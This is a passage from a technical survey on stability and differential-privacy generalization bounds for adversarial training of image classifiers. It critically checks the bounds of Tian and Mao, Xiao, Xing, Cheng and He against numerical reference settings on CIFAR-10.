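For fixed T, the second term falls as 1/n, even under sign-PGD. But practical training uses every example, so the term no longer shrinks as n grows. In the reference setup, the two training runs differ with probability 0.80, which makes the second term 2.8L_x. Training in batches raises it to 3.5L_x.

The same correction reduces the difference from the bound of Xiao and colleagues, in which the adversarial term does not contain n. If their convex proof added that term only after the runs separate, the term would also fall as 1/n for fixed T. For the sign function, the upper bound on q_c gives an increase per step at least as large as their term does, because at distances of at least c it allows the perturbed inputs to be at least 2ρ√d apart.

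### Growth with the number of steps

The sum in the main theorem contains powers of at least 2. With unit constants and q_c(π) = 0, which describes ordinary training, the bound on the ordinary gap is

$$\frac{2}{50{,}000}\,\big(2^{T+1}-1\big).$$

The bound is 0.66 after 13 steps and 1.31 after 14. With batches of 128, 14 steps cover less than 4% of one epoch. Keeping the bound below 1 for 80,000 steps would take about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ training examples. The bound goes to zero as n grows only if T is fixed, and training of ordinary length would need more examples than anyone could collect to make it small. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues described adversarial training with SGD as not uniformly stable. That description is compatible with a 1/n rate whose constant grows exponentially with T.

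Much of the bound's early growth comes from replacing the step size α by 1/β. In the reference run, β = 1, so a step of 0.01 is treated as a step of 1. The table shows how many steps the bound takes to pass 1, first as stated and then with the actual step size. It applies to the ordinary or exact adversarial loss and assumes ten attack steps of 2/255, c = 0.02, and L, β, Γ and β_x equal to 1. In two rows, tanh(γv) replaces the sign function, and γ controls its steepness.

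| Function in the training attack | Limit on q_c(π) | Non-convex, as stated | Non-convex, α = 0.01 | Convex, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0 | 14 | 1,000 | 2.5 million |
| Raw gradient, or tanh with γ = 1 | 0.081 | 13 | 950 | 9,400 |
| tanh with γ = 10 | 1.13 | 9 | 520 | 910 |
| Sign | 174 | 2 | 16 | 16 |

The bounds rank the attacks in the intended order, but every bound for an actual attack becomes vacuous long before step 80,000. Step sizes of 1/t would make the bounds grow as a power of T instead of exponentially, as in the non-convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues, but those step sizes add up to only about 12 over 80,000 steps.

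Convexity removes the term αβ from the growth per step, so the base of the powers becomes 1 + q_c(π)Γ/β. Without an attack, the bound grows linearly and matches the bound of Hardt and colleagues up to constants. Any positive expansiveness makes the growth exponential again. With the actual step size, the bound stays below 1 for the whole reference run only if Γq_c(π) is below about 0.006, a thirteenth of the raw-gradient value in the table. For an exact attack on a convex loss, the √T bound gives 0.28 at the same radius, because it uses the convexity of the adversarial loss. Tian and Mao cannot use that property because they allow arbitrary perturbations.

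If the loss is μ-strongly convex and q_c(π) is below μ/(2Γ), the bound stops growing with T:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_T \le \frac{4L}{n\,(\mu-2\Gamma q_c(\pi))}.$$

With L = Γ = 1 and μ = 0.0005, a common strength of weight decay, the bound on the gap is 0.16 without an attack. This result applies only if q_c(π) is below 0.00025, which is hundreds of times smaller than the raw-gradient limit.

### Replacing the sign function

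To test whether expansiveness matters, Tian and Mao trained networks with either the raw gradient or tanh(γv) in place of the sign function, for γ between 1 and 100,000. The tanh function is close to the sign function when γ is large and nearly linear when γ is small. They used an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and a 34-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-100, all at radius 8/255 with ten attack steps.

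On CIFAR-10, lowering γ narrowed the gap between training and test error on clean images, under the training attack, and under sign-PGD. Trends were similar on the other two datasets. At γ = 100,000, test error under the training attack rose after the first learning-rate cut, as in ordinary robust overfitting, but at γ = 10 it did not. With the raw gradient, the gap stayed small throughout training.

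However, the networks trained with weaker attacks remained vulnerable to sign-PGD even on their training images, so they had high robust error on both training and test data despite their small generalization gaps. Tian and Mao conclude that the sign function helps solve the inner maximization but worsens generalization.

The experiment does not separate those two effects, because all the attacks used the same step size. If the input gradient has length at most 1, ten raw-gradient steps of 2/255 move an image by at most 0.08, while a corner of the permitted box is 1.74 from the original image. Training with the raw-gradient attack is then close to training at a much smaller radius, where generalization gaps are already known to be small.

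Test error on clean images fell as γ decreased, and Tian and Mao suggest that the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness may be a side effect of sign-PGD. But a weaker training attack would also lower clean error, since ordinary training, which uses no attack, gives the best clean accuracy.

### Steps measured in other norms

Tian and Mao then varied the shape of the attack step. A sign step is the best step for a linear approximation of the loss when no coordinate may change by more than κ. Limiting the step's a-norm instead gives a family of attacks. With a = 2 the attack follows the normalized gradient, and with a = 1 it changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient. They kept the permitted box the same and chose step sizes so that every set of allowed steps had the same volume.

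Larger values of *a* tended to give larger gaps. Nearly all the attacks with *a* ≥ 1.3 gave gaps above 30 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Test error rose late in training for *a* = 2 and *a* = 6, but not for *a* = 1. Sign-PGD was still the strongest attack, including on training images.

To explain the trend, Tian and Mao proved that the Lipschitz constant of the step function is at least

$$\frac{1}{r\,d^{1/a}}$$

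on gradients whose coordinates all have size at least r. This lower bound rises with a, by a factor of 3,072 on CIFAR-10 between a = 1 and the sign function. But expansiveness depends on the Lipschitz constant multiplied by the step size, and equal volumes require steps about 1,130 times larger at a = 1. The product rises by a factor of only 2.7.

The lower bound also does not show the discontinuity at a = 1, where the step switches from changing one pixel value to changing another when their gradients tie. The a = 1 attack can alter at most 10 of the 3,072 pixel values in ten steps, which is a simpler explanation for its small gap. At a = 2 the step function is continuous except where the gradient is zero, yet the network still overfits. Tian and Mao suggest that the poor results across the family may reflect an intrinsic difficulty in adversarial training.

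They say their main limitation is that they proved only upper bounds, which can guarantee good generalization but may not be enough to explain poor generalization. They still argue that their experiments suggest the bound may well explain robust overfitting. The experiments support the predicted ordering of attacks but did not measure q_c, and attack strength predicts much the same ordering.

### Fewer attack steps, and attacks that change during training

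The limit on expansiveness also rises with the number of attack steps K. For tanh with γ = 10, reducing K from ten to three lowers the limit in the table from 1.13 to 0.25. However, fewer steps also weaken the attack, a trade-off that Tian (2025) describes in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*. His theorem on how closely PGD approaches the maximum only partly supports this trade-off, because for general losses the bound on the shortfall includes a term that does not shrink with K. With the raw gradient, the bound falls as 1/K if the loss is concave in the input, but a network's loss is not. The bounds in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) suggest that the generalization gap is also smaller when training updates perturbations and parameters together.

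Expansiveness is a supremum over all parameter vectors, so it cannot show how an attack changes during training. To study this change, Tian saved networks at different epochs of adversarial training and used each to perturb both the training and test images. He then trained a new network on the perturbed training images and tested it on the perturbed test images. On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error was 3.6% with the perturbations from epoch 80 and 27.7% with those from epoch 120. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 19% to 49%. Robust overfitting began in the same period, around the first learning-rate cut. On MNIST, the new networks' error stayed low and there was no robust overfitting.

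Tian connects the rise to local dispersion, which measures how much the perturbations vary between nearby inputs and which also increased during training. He does not know why local dispersion increases. It measures sensitivity to the input, while expansiveness measures sensitivity to the parameters, and he leaves the mathematical relation between them open.

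## Training algorithms designed to be stable

The stability bounds so far apply to unmodified adversarial training. Another approach is to change the training algorithm so that a better bound holds. Researchers have tried adding noise to smooth the loss, replacing the training loss with a smooth envelope, and updating the perturbation together with the weights. Such a change helps in practice only if its theorem covers the algorithm that people run on networks, and if the smaller generalization gap comes from lower robust test error rather than higher training error.

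### Smoothing the loss with noise

In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng identified two sources of kinks in the adversarial loss when the ordinary loss is smooth. Some kinks occur at particular parameters regardless of the data, such as θ = 0 in the one-parameter example. Others occur where the model fits a training example exactly, and training pushes the model towards these points. The loss there has almost no gradient in the input, so no attack direction is better than another, and a tiny change in θ can reverse the perturbation.

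Their algorithm changes each SGD step as follows:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise to every parameter and every input coordinate.
2. Attack the noisy input, using the noisy parameters.
3. Compute the gradient at that point, apply it to the original parameters, and project the result back into a ball.

With an exact attack, the average update follows the gradient of an averaged adversarial loss,

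$$\bar h(\theta; x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,h(\theta+\xi Z;\, x+\xi_x Z',\, y),$$

where Z and Z′ are standard Gaussian vectors and ξ and ξ_x set the size of the noise. In the one-parameter example, if the runs at 0.00001 and −0.00001 both add the same noise with ξ = 0.01, they usually land on the same side of the kink and receive the same gradient. They land on opposite sides with a probability of only about 0.0008.

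Xing and colleagues proved a bound for linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, with Gaussian inputs and Euclidean attacks. Let φ be the probability that the noise fails to avoid a kink, and ζ the largest distance between the perturbation found and the exact one. For small enough steps and most pairs of neighbouring training sets, the expected distance between the two runs is of order

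$$\alpha\sqrt{T}\Big(\sqrt{\varphi}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big) + \alpha T\Big(\varphi+\frac{1}{n}+\zeta\Big).$$

The non-smooth bound of Bassily and colleagues has order α√T + αT/n, so noise shrinks its first term if φ is small. With all constants equal to 1 and φ = ζ = 0, the new expression is 0.029 on the reference run, compared with 2.8 for the old one. To keep the new expression below 0.25, φ must be at most about 0.0002 if the attack is exact. If φ is zero, ζ must be below 0.0003, which is about a hundredth of the change allowed to a single pixel.

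The theorem covers most training sets, not all, so it does not establish uniform stability. Xing and colleagues instead use an average form of stability to bound the mean squared gap. The last step takes a square root, so a distance of 0.029 allows a typical gap of about 0.29.

### What the noise costs

Noise makes the training loss harder to minimize. In the convergence theorem of Xing and colleagues, it adds a term of order Lξ√p to the bound on the excess training loss, because the noise added to the p parameters has length about ξ√p. Smoothing therefore makes this bound depend on the number of parameters.

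A general calculation shows how much such noise could change the loss. Averaging a loss with Lipschitz constant L over the noise makes it smooth, with β at most 0.8L/ξ. With L = 1, the convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues allows the reference step size of 0.01 if β is at most 200, which this formula guarantees when ξ is at least 0.004. With ξ = 0.004 and 46 million parameters, the noise vector has length 27, so the averaged loss could differ from the original by up to 27. Random noise usually changes the loss much less than this, but the theory does not guarantee it.

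In a simulation, Xing and colleagues trained a linear regression with 10 coefficients on 1,000 examples. After each step they estimated β by dividing the change in the gradient by the change in the parameters. Noise of size 0.02 lowered the average ratio from 179 to 168 and the 99.9th percentile from 323 to 234. But consecutive gradients came from different batches, so the ratio also measures differences between examples. If β were 168, the step size would have to be below 0.006, and the simulation used 0.01.

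The paper also proves a theorem for two-layer networks in which only the hidden layer is trained. The theorem assumes lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their starting values. It bounds the change in loss directly because Xing and colleagues considered a bound on parameter distance of little use for networks with so many parameters. No theorem covers the deep networks they trained on CIFAR-10. Noise reduced the gap between training and test performance in those networks, but it can also raise training error, so the smaller gap alone does not show that robust test error fell.

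ℓ∞ attacks make the smoothing harder. With a Euclidean attack, the linear regression loss has kinks only where all the weights are zero or the prediction is exact. With an ℓ∞ attack, it also has a kink wherever any single weight is zero. Xing and colleagues found that noise still helps but gives worse bounds on both stability and training loss.

*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) used another kind of smoothing, EntropySGD, and showed that it can make the adversarial loss smoother. EntropySGD replaces the loss at θ with a soft minimum over nearby parameters, whereas the Moreau envelope uses an exact minimum, which leaves the best solutions unchanged.

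### The Moreau envelope

Xiao and colleagues built their 2024 algorithm on the Moreau envelope of the adversarial training loss R_S. For a reference point u and a weight λ, the envelope is

$$M_S(u) = \min_\theta\Big[R_S(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-u\|^2\Big].$$

The minimization favors parameters that have a low loss and are close to u. In the one-parameter example with x = 0, the adversarial loss is ρ|θ|. Its envelope is the parabola λu²/2 when |u| is at most ρ/λ, and the straight line ρ|u| − ρ²/(2λ) beyond that. The envelope doesn't have the loss's kink at zero, but its minimum is still there.

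For any loss, M_S and R_S have the same global minimizers. Choosing θ = u shows that M_S(u) is at most R_S(u), and M_S(u) is never below the smallest value of R_S.

For networks, the method needs the adversarial loss to be weakly convex, so that a large enough penalty makes the inner problem convex. This follows if the ordinary loss is β-smooth:

1. For every fixed perturbation δ, adding (β/2)‖θ‖² to the ordinary loss makes it convex in θ.
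2. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so the maximum over δ of these sums is convex.
3. The added term does not depend on δ. The maximum is therefore the adversarial loss plus (β/2)‖θ‖².

β doesn't depend on the radius ρ, so the same β works for every attack. If λ exceeds β, the inner problem is strongly convex and has a single minimizer, θ_S(u).

### How the radius drops out of the bound

Replacing one training example changes the gradient of R_S by at most 2L/n. A function that is μ-strongly convex has a minimizer that moves by at most 1/μ times such a change, whether or not the function has kinks. Here μ is λ − β, so

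$$\|\theta_S(u)-\theta_{S'}(u)\| \le \frac{2L}{(\lambda-\beta)\,n}.$$

Kinks add a term in ρ to the bound for SGD. Solving the inner problem exactly avoids this term because only the location of the minimizer matters.

The outer problem is to minimize M_S(u). The envelope's gradient is λ(u − θ_S(u)), and gradient descent with step size α gives

$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\lambda\,(\theta_S(u)-u).$$

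Each step moves u part of the way towards the inner minimizer. If the adversarial loss is convex, the envelope is smooth and convex, so a gradient step on it does not increase the distance between two runs. Swapping one training example changes the envelope's gradient by at most 2L/n. Summing over the steps bounds the generalization gap by (2L²/n)∑α_t, the same as Hardt and colleagues' bound for smooth convex losses.

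In practice, Xiao and colleagues solve the inner problem only approximately, by running SGD for N steps. If this leaves the parameters a distance e from the exact minimizer, the convex bound becomes

$$\text{gap} \le L\Big(\frac{2L}{n}+2\lambda e\Big)\sum_t\alpha_t.$$

For a non-convex loss, the envelope has smoothness constant β_M, the larger of λ and λβ/(λ − β). With outer step sizes of c/t and an inner error e of order 1/n, the bound has order T^q/n, where q = cβ_M. Xiao and colleagues compare this with T^qρ + T^q/n for SGD, but q and T are defined differently there. In the SGD bound, q comes from SGD's step-size schedule and T counts individual updates, while in the T^q/n bound, T counts outer steps, each containing a whole inner loop.

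Their appendix gives a smaller exponent, q/(1 + q), by assuming that the two runs stay identical until SGD picks the differing example. This assumption doesn't hold for the outer problem, because θ_S(u) depends on the whole training set and can differ between the runs from the first step. The exponent q = cβ_M doesn't need that assumption.

### From exact minimization to one epoch

In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues ran one epoch of SGD between updates of u and set α_t = 1/(λt). With this schedule, u is the plain average of the weights from the end of each epoch, and the penalty pulls the current weights towards that average.

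The schedule gives q = 1 when λ is at least 2β, just outside the theorem's condition q < 1. The argument still works, however, and adding up the steps gives

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{2L^2T}{(\lambda-\beta)\,n} + 2LeT.$$

For 200 epochs on the reference data, with L = β = 1 and λ = 2, the first term is 0.008 and the second is 400e, so the whole bound stays below 0.25 only if e is below about 0.0006. If the parameters lie in a region of diameter 1, the convergence theorem in the paper limits e to 3/√N. One pass over the data in single-example steps gives a limit of 0.013, which makes the whole bound 5.4. Guaranteeing that e is below 0.0006 would take about 500 passes for each update of u. Xiao and colleagues state that their convex guarantee needs order n² steps in total, the same order that SGD needs on a non-smooth loss.

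They also acknowledge that β is hard to estimate, so a user cannot easily tell whether λ is large enough. There may be no suitable λ for ReLU networks. A unit with a negative output weight can create an upward-pointing kink in the loss, like the peak of −|θ|, and no quadratic penalty makes such a kink convex. The theorem therefore does not cover ReLU networks or an inner loop of one epoch.

Related methods have other limits. Moreau–Yosida smoothing applies the envelope to each example separately. It takes on the order of n^4.5 steps in the analysis cited by Xiao and colleagues, and it requires a copy of the network for every example, or about 2.3 trillion numbers for the reference run. Weight decay corresponds to fixing u at zero, so making a weakly convex loss convex could require a penalty strong enough to change which parameters are best.

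### Accuracy with the envelope method

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer wide residual network. The table shows robust test accuracy under AutoAttack. The SGD baselines come from earlier work by Gowal and colleagues, and the extra data are images that another classifier labelled.

| Training loss | Extra data | SGD (%) | Envelope method (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
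| Adversarial loss | No | 50.80 | 51.66 | 0.86 |
| TRADES | No | 51.91 | 55.23 | 3.32 |
| Adversarial loss | Yes | 58.41 | 59.14 | 0.73 |
| TRADES | Yes | 59.45 | 62.76 | 3.31 |

The method raised test accuracy, so it does more than raise training error. In separate runs on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it also kept robust test accuracy from falling late in training, while the network continued to fit the training examples well. A generalization gap remained, and it narrowed as the training set grew.

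The improvement seems to come from averaging the weights rather than from the envelope. When λ is zero, the penalty disappears and the method becomes stochastic weight averaging, which Xiao and colleagues analysed in 2022. In a comparison using TRADES, robust accuracy was 63.17% at λ = 0 and between 62.40% and 63.86% for eleven values of λ from 0.00001 to 100,000, with no clear trend. The amount of averaging mattered much more. Replacing u completely at each update gave 56.86%, while keeping 99.5% of the old value gave 63.17%.

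Xiao and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the robust gap has two additive parts, one of order T^qρ that their method removes and one of order T^q/n that more data reduces. The table is consistent with this, since the method improves accuracy by nearly the same amount with and without extra data. But additive gains in accuracy do not show which term of a bound caused them. For given L and β, the new bound is also the same at every radius ρ, so it cannot explain why robust generalization gets harder as ρ grows.

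Their synthetic experiment is less convincing. They fitted 10 parameters to Gaussian data with the loss ‖θ − z‖₁, using between 10 and 100,000 samples. They report that the generalization gap went to zero for the envelope method but not for SGD. With 10 parameters, however, uniform convergence implies that the gap for this loss goes to zero as the number of samples grows, whichever algorithm chooses θ. The remaining difference may be optimization error, because SGD with a fixed step size keeps moving around the minimum.

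### Updating the perturbation and weights together

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019 to save computation, reuses each batch m times instead of running several attack steps before each weight update. It starts from a random perturbation, and on each pass it updates both the weights and the perturbation using gradients from one backpropagation.

In *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, Cheng, Fu and Farnia compared the stability of free training with that of full inner maximization. They assumed that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is Lipschitz and β-smooth in the weights and perturbation jointly. They did not assume that it is convex in the weights or concave in the perturbation. The attack has Euclidean radius ρ, and the step size for the weights decays as c/t.

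For full maximization with one example per batch, their bound is the same as that of Wang and colleagues with η = 2βρ. It has order (T/n)^(b/(b+1)), where b = βc, so it does not shrink with more data if the number of passes is fixed.

For free training, Cheng and colleagues also assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation always has length at least 1/ψ. The following steps show how this controls the distance between two runs on a shared batch:

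1. Both runs start from the same random perturbation, so at first only their weights differ.
2. An attack step of length κ follows the normalized gradient. If the gradient has length at least 1/ψ, this step increases the difference between the perturbations by at most κψβ times the combined difference in weights and perturbations.
3. A weight update of size c/(mt) increases the difference in weights by at most b/(mt) times the same combined difference.
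4. After m passes, the difference in weights has grown by a factor of at most 1 + b_F/t, where

$$b_F = b\Big(1+\frac{b}{m}+\kappa\psi\beta\Big)^{m-1}.$$

Using this growth factor in Hardt and colleagues' argument for non-convex losses gives a bound of order (T/m)^(b_F/(b_F+1))/n. Unlike the bound for full maximization, it has no separate term to account for perturbations jumping by 2ρ. For a fixed number of passes over the training data, the bound shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(b_F+1)).

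The bound can shrink very slowly as the amount of data grows. With m = 8, κ = ρ = 0.5 and the other constants equal to 1, b_F is 30, and ten times as much data lowers the bound by only 7%. The table gives the values for 80,000 weight updates on 50,000 examples.

| Batch size | Full maximization | Free training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| 128 | 29 | 19 |

With single-example batches, free training draws only 10,000 batches in 80,000 updates, so the probability that it uses the differing example is at most 0.2. This alone limits the gap to 0.2, so the value of 0.18 is only a small improvement. With ordinary batches, both bounds are vacuous.

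Part of the difference between the bounds comes from their proofs. The full-maximization proof allows the worst perturbation to change to any other point in the ball, while the free-training proof tracks the perturbation step by step. Step-by-step tracking also works for PGD with a fixed number of normalized-gradient steps and a shared random start, where it would give a bound without the separate 2ρ term. Tian and Mao used a similar approach. The theorems therefore do not show that stability improves because free training updates the weights and the perturbation together.

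The lower limit on the input gradient is hard to satisfy for a well-trained network, because the gradient approaches zero when the network fits an example almost perfectly. Xing and colleagues identified this situation as a source of kinks. With ψ = 10 instead of 1, b_F rises from 30 to about 320,000. The Euclidean radius also matters, because for ℓ∞ attacks the sign function jumps even when the gradient is far from zero.

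Cheng and colleagues report that free training gave considerably smaller generalization gaps than ordinary adversarial training over a similar number of iterations, on standard image datasets and networks. A free version of TRADES also had a smaller gap than the usual version. They cite earlier work in which free training was about as robust as ordinary adversarial training. If test robustness is about the same, the smaller gap must come mostly from higher robust training error, and the main benefit of free training is less computation rather than better robustness on new images.

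Their theory gives a comparable bound for fast adversarial training, which takes a single attack step from a random start. But fast training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. Such a network fails under PGD on both training and test images, so its robust gap can be small even when its robust error is close to 1.

Xing and colleagues seem to advise the opposite, since their bound improves when the attack is more accurate. In their simulations, adding random errors to the exact perturbation widened the gap in every setting. Free training also uses an inexact attack, but under the assumptions above its perturbations depend smoothly on the weights. Two runs with similar weights and the same random start therefore make similar errors, so the attack can be weak without making the runs' weights diverge.

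## A stability bound derived from differential privacy

The stability proofs so far track the distance between two training runs, and kinks in the adversarial loss can make that distance grow. Another approach treats the learned parameters as random and compares how likely each outcome is under two training sets that differ in one example. It needs neither convexity nor smoothness. He, Fu and colleagues used it in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* to derive bounds that do not explicitly depend on the number of parameters.

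### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any single record in the data. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and every set B of possible outputs,

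$$P(A(S)\in B) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(S')\in B) + \delta.$$

Here δ is a small probability, not an input perturbation. When ε and δ are both near zero, the two training sets produce almost the same distribution of learned parameters.

Suppose someone sees the learned parameters and has to guess which of the two sets produced them. Let e₁ be the probability of guessing S′ when the answer is S, and e₂ the probability of the opposite mistake. Kairouz and colleagues show that the definition is equivalent to requiring e₁ + e^ε e₂ ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε e₁ + e₂ ≥ 1 − δ for every guessing rule. Adding the two inequalities gives

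$$e_1+e_2 \ge \frac{2(1-\delta)}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Blind guessing has e₁ + e₂ = 1. With a negligible δ, the smallest possible sum is 0.95 at ε = 0.1 and 0.013 at ε = 5, so at ε = 5 the guess can be right almost every time.

### From privacy to stability

Suppose the adversarial loss h lies between 0 and 1. He, Fu and colleagues prove that privacy implies uniform stability as follows:

1. Fix a test example z. The expected loss E h(A(S); z) equals the integral of P(h(A(S); z) > t) over t from 0 to 1.
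2. For each t, apply the definition of privacy to the set of parameters with loss above t. Integrating gives E h(A(S); z) ≤ e^ε E h(A(S′); z) + δ.
3. Multiply by e^(−ε) and rearrange. The difference between the two expected losses is at most (1 − e^(−ε)) E h(A(S); z) + δe^(−ε).
4. The expected loss is at most 1, and the same argument works with S and S′ exchanged.

Since the expected gap is at most s, this gives

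$$\text{gap} \le s \le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}+\delta e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

The proof works for any bounded loss, however abruptly the worst perturbation changes with the parameters.

The right-hand side is below 1 whenever δ < 1, so the bound is never formally vacuous, but it is useless for large ε. At ε = 3 the bound is 0.95. ε must be at most 0.29 to bring it down to 0.25, the gap measured on a ResNet-18.

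The inequality for e₁ + e₂ gives a sharper result. Two distributions can differ in the expectation of h by at most the largest difference in the probability they give to any set, which is 1 minus the smallest possible e₁ + e₂. Hence

$$s \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

which is about half the previous bound when ε is small.

### Robustified intensity and one training step

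To apply the lemma, He, Fu and colleagues need a value of ε for adversarial training. They start with the largest gradient that any example can produce. Let L_t be the largest norm of the adversarial loss gradient at step t, over all possible examples, and let L_t⁰ be the same quantity for a run of ordinary training. They define the robustified intensity of the step and of the whole run as

$$I_t = \frac{L_t}{L_t^0}, \qquad I_{1:T} = \Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t^4\Big)^{1/4}.$$

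The fourth power simplifies a later step of the proof. Searching all possible examples is impossible, so the implementation uses the largest gradient in the current batch.

Their main assumption concerns the gradient of a randomly drawn batch. They model it as the gradient over the full training set plus Laplace noise of scale b, so that a noise vector v has density proportional to e^(−‖v‖/b). Changing one training example moves the full gradient by at most 2L_t/n. By the triangle inequality, it changes the logarithm of the density at any point by at most

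$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{2L_t}{nb} = \frac{2L_t^0 I_t}{nb}.$$

Each step is therefore ε_t-differentially private, with δ = 0.

In the second form of ε_t, L_t⁰ cancels and only L_t/b matters, so a higher intensity does not by itself mean worse privacy. Comparing adversarial with ordinary training through I_t also assumes that b is the same for both. If an attack doubled every example's gradient, the intensity would be 2, but the batch noise would also double and the privacy loss would be the same as in ordinary training.

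### Composition over the whole run

Privacy losses accumulate when an algorithm uses the same data repeatedly. The simplest composition theorem adds the values of ε_t. With a constant ratio L/b and the n and T of the reference run, the total is 3.2L/b. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that simple addition cannot be improved in general if δ must be zero, but that the outputs with the largest privacy loss can be extremely rare. Allowing a positive δ makes it possible to ignore these outputs, which gives a much smaller total.

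He, Fu and colleagues use a composition theorem from He, Wang and Tao (2020), in *Tighter Generalization Bounds for Iterative Differentially Private Learning Algorithms*, a paper that also claims bounds that do not rely on model size. It gives

$$\varepsilon = \sum_t \varepsilon_t\tanh(\varepsilon_t/2) + \Big(2\ln(1/\delta)\sum_t \varepsilon_t^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The loss at each step is random and can be positive or negative. Its average is only about ε_t²/2 for small ε_t, which accounts for the first term. The fluctuations around that average partly cancel across steps, so their sum grows like √T. The authors call this the tightest composition theorem, although Kairouz and colleagues had already found the exact optimum for steps with equal privacy parameters.

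They set δ = δ′/n for a constant δ′. With a constant ratio L/b, the result is

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{2L}{nb}\sqrt{2T\ln\frac{n}{\delta'}} + \frac{2TL^2}{n^2b^2}.$$

The table shows the resulting bounds on the average gap for the reference run, with δ′ = 1 and the tiny δ term dropped.

| Ratio L/b | Total ε | Bound of He, Fu and colleagues | Sharper conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.026 |
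| 10 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

A measured generalization gap sets a lower limit on ε. By the sharper conversion, a gap of 0.25 requires ε to be at least 0.51, so a ratio of 1 cannot describe a network that overfits as much as the ResNet-18. Random labels give a stricter limit, which also applies to training on real labels because the definition of privacy covers every possible training set. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues measured a gap of 0.90 on random labels, which requires ε to be at least 2.9. If adversarial training in the reference run can memorize random labels equally well, L/b must be above 50.

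The step size does not appear in the bound because it multiplies the gradient and its noise equally. The bound therefore stays the same even if the step size is so small that the network hardly learns. Momentum does not affect the bound either, since it only recombines gradients that the analysis has already counted. The bound grows with √T, so with constant L/b it rises by about 40% over the last 100 epochs of the schedule of Rice and colleagues, compared with 5% for the convex stability bound. The cut in the learning rate has no direct effect on the privacy bound.

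### The two rates

For a fixed number of steps, the average bound is of order √(ln n)/n. To get a bound for a single training set, He, Fu and colleagues insert the same s into Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 theorem, which multiplies s by two factors of order ln n and adds a term of order 1/√n. They report a rate of 1/√n because the term with s eventually falls faster than the added term. But at the size of CIFAR-10, with L/b = 1, a failure probability of 0.01 and constants set to 1, the term with s is about 8.6, while the added term is 0.01. The high-probability bound is therefore vacuous even for the smallest ratio in the table.

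Both rates also depend on keeping T fixed as the dataset grows. People usually fix the number of passes instead. With K passes in batches of m examples, T equals Kn/m, and the average bound becomes of order

$$\frac{L}{b}\sqrt{\frac{K\ln n}{mn}}.$$

If the number of passes is fixed instead of T, the average bound scales as √(ln n/n) instead of √(ln n)/n, and the high-probability bound scales as (ln n)^(5/2)/√n. With L/b = 1, ten times as much data then lowers the average bound on the reference run less than threefold, compared with about ninefold when T is fixed.

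### Experiments with intensity and gap

He, Fu and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used radii from 0 to 10/255 in steps of 1/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and from 0 to 300/255 in steps of 25/255 for Euclidean attacks, which makes 48 combinations of dataset, attack norm and radius. Each run took 80,000 steps in batches of 128, with momentum and an initial learning rate of 0.1 that fell tenfold every 30,000 steps. PGD took eight steps of size ρ/4. They calculated the largest gradient norm in a batch every 100 steps, which gave 800 values per run.

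The intensity rose with the radius, and accuracy under attack rose with the intensity. The generalization gap, defined here as training accuracy minus test accuracy, also rose with the intensity for both datasets and both attack norms. Plots with fitted fourth-order curves show these relations.

The results match the predicted direction, but they do not isolate the effect of the intensity. The radius ρ also changes from run to run, and a larger radius can raise both the intensity and the gap. Any bound that increases with ρ therefore predicts the same pattern. He, Fu and colleagues did not compare runs with the same radius but different intensities.

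They also measured privacy with a membership inference attack, which classifies an image as part of the training set if the network's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. The attack's accuracy also rose with the intensity. But with equal numbers of training and test images, that accuracy equals one half plus half the difference between the shares of training and test images above the threshold. It therefore measures a generalization gap in confidence and adds little independent evidence.

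He, Fu and colleagues support their claim about model size by noting that the gradient norms are very small compared with the tens of millions of parameters. The bound depends on the ratio of the gradient norm to b, so this comparison does not test it. They did not report b, and readers cannot recover it from their histograms of gradient noise because they divided the noise by its standard deviation. All their runs also used networks of one width and depth, so the results do not show how L/b changes with the number of parameters.

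### Batch sampling is not added noise

The evidence for the Laplace law comes from histograms of ten million noise values each. Each value is one component of the difference between a batch gradient and the full gradient in ordinary training, but the theorem needs the law to hold in adversarial training. The histograms pool components whose variances may differ. A mixture of Gaussians with exponentially distributed variances is a Laplace distribution, so the pooled values could look Laplace even if each component were Gaussian. The privacy proof also depends on the joint distribution of the components, which their individual distributions do not determine.

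Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, write the noise as the matrix of per-example gradients multiplied by a random vector recording which examples are in the batch. The noise therefore depends on the data and lies in the span of at most n gradients. On the reference run, that span has at most 50,000 of the 46 million dimensions, whereas Laplace noise would extend in every direction. They conclude that the noise is neither Gaussian nor heavy-tailed Lévy. In tests they cite, it looked Gaussian early in training for batches above 256, but not in general.

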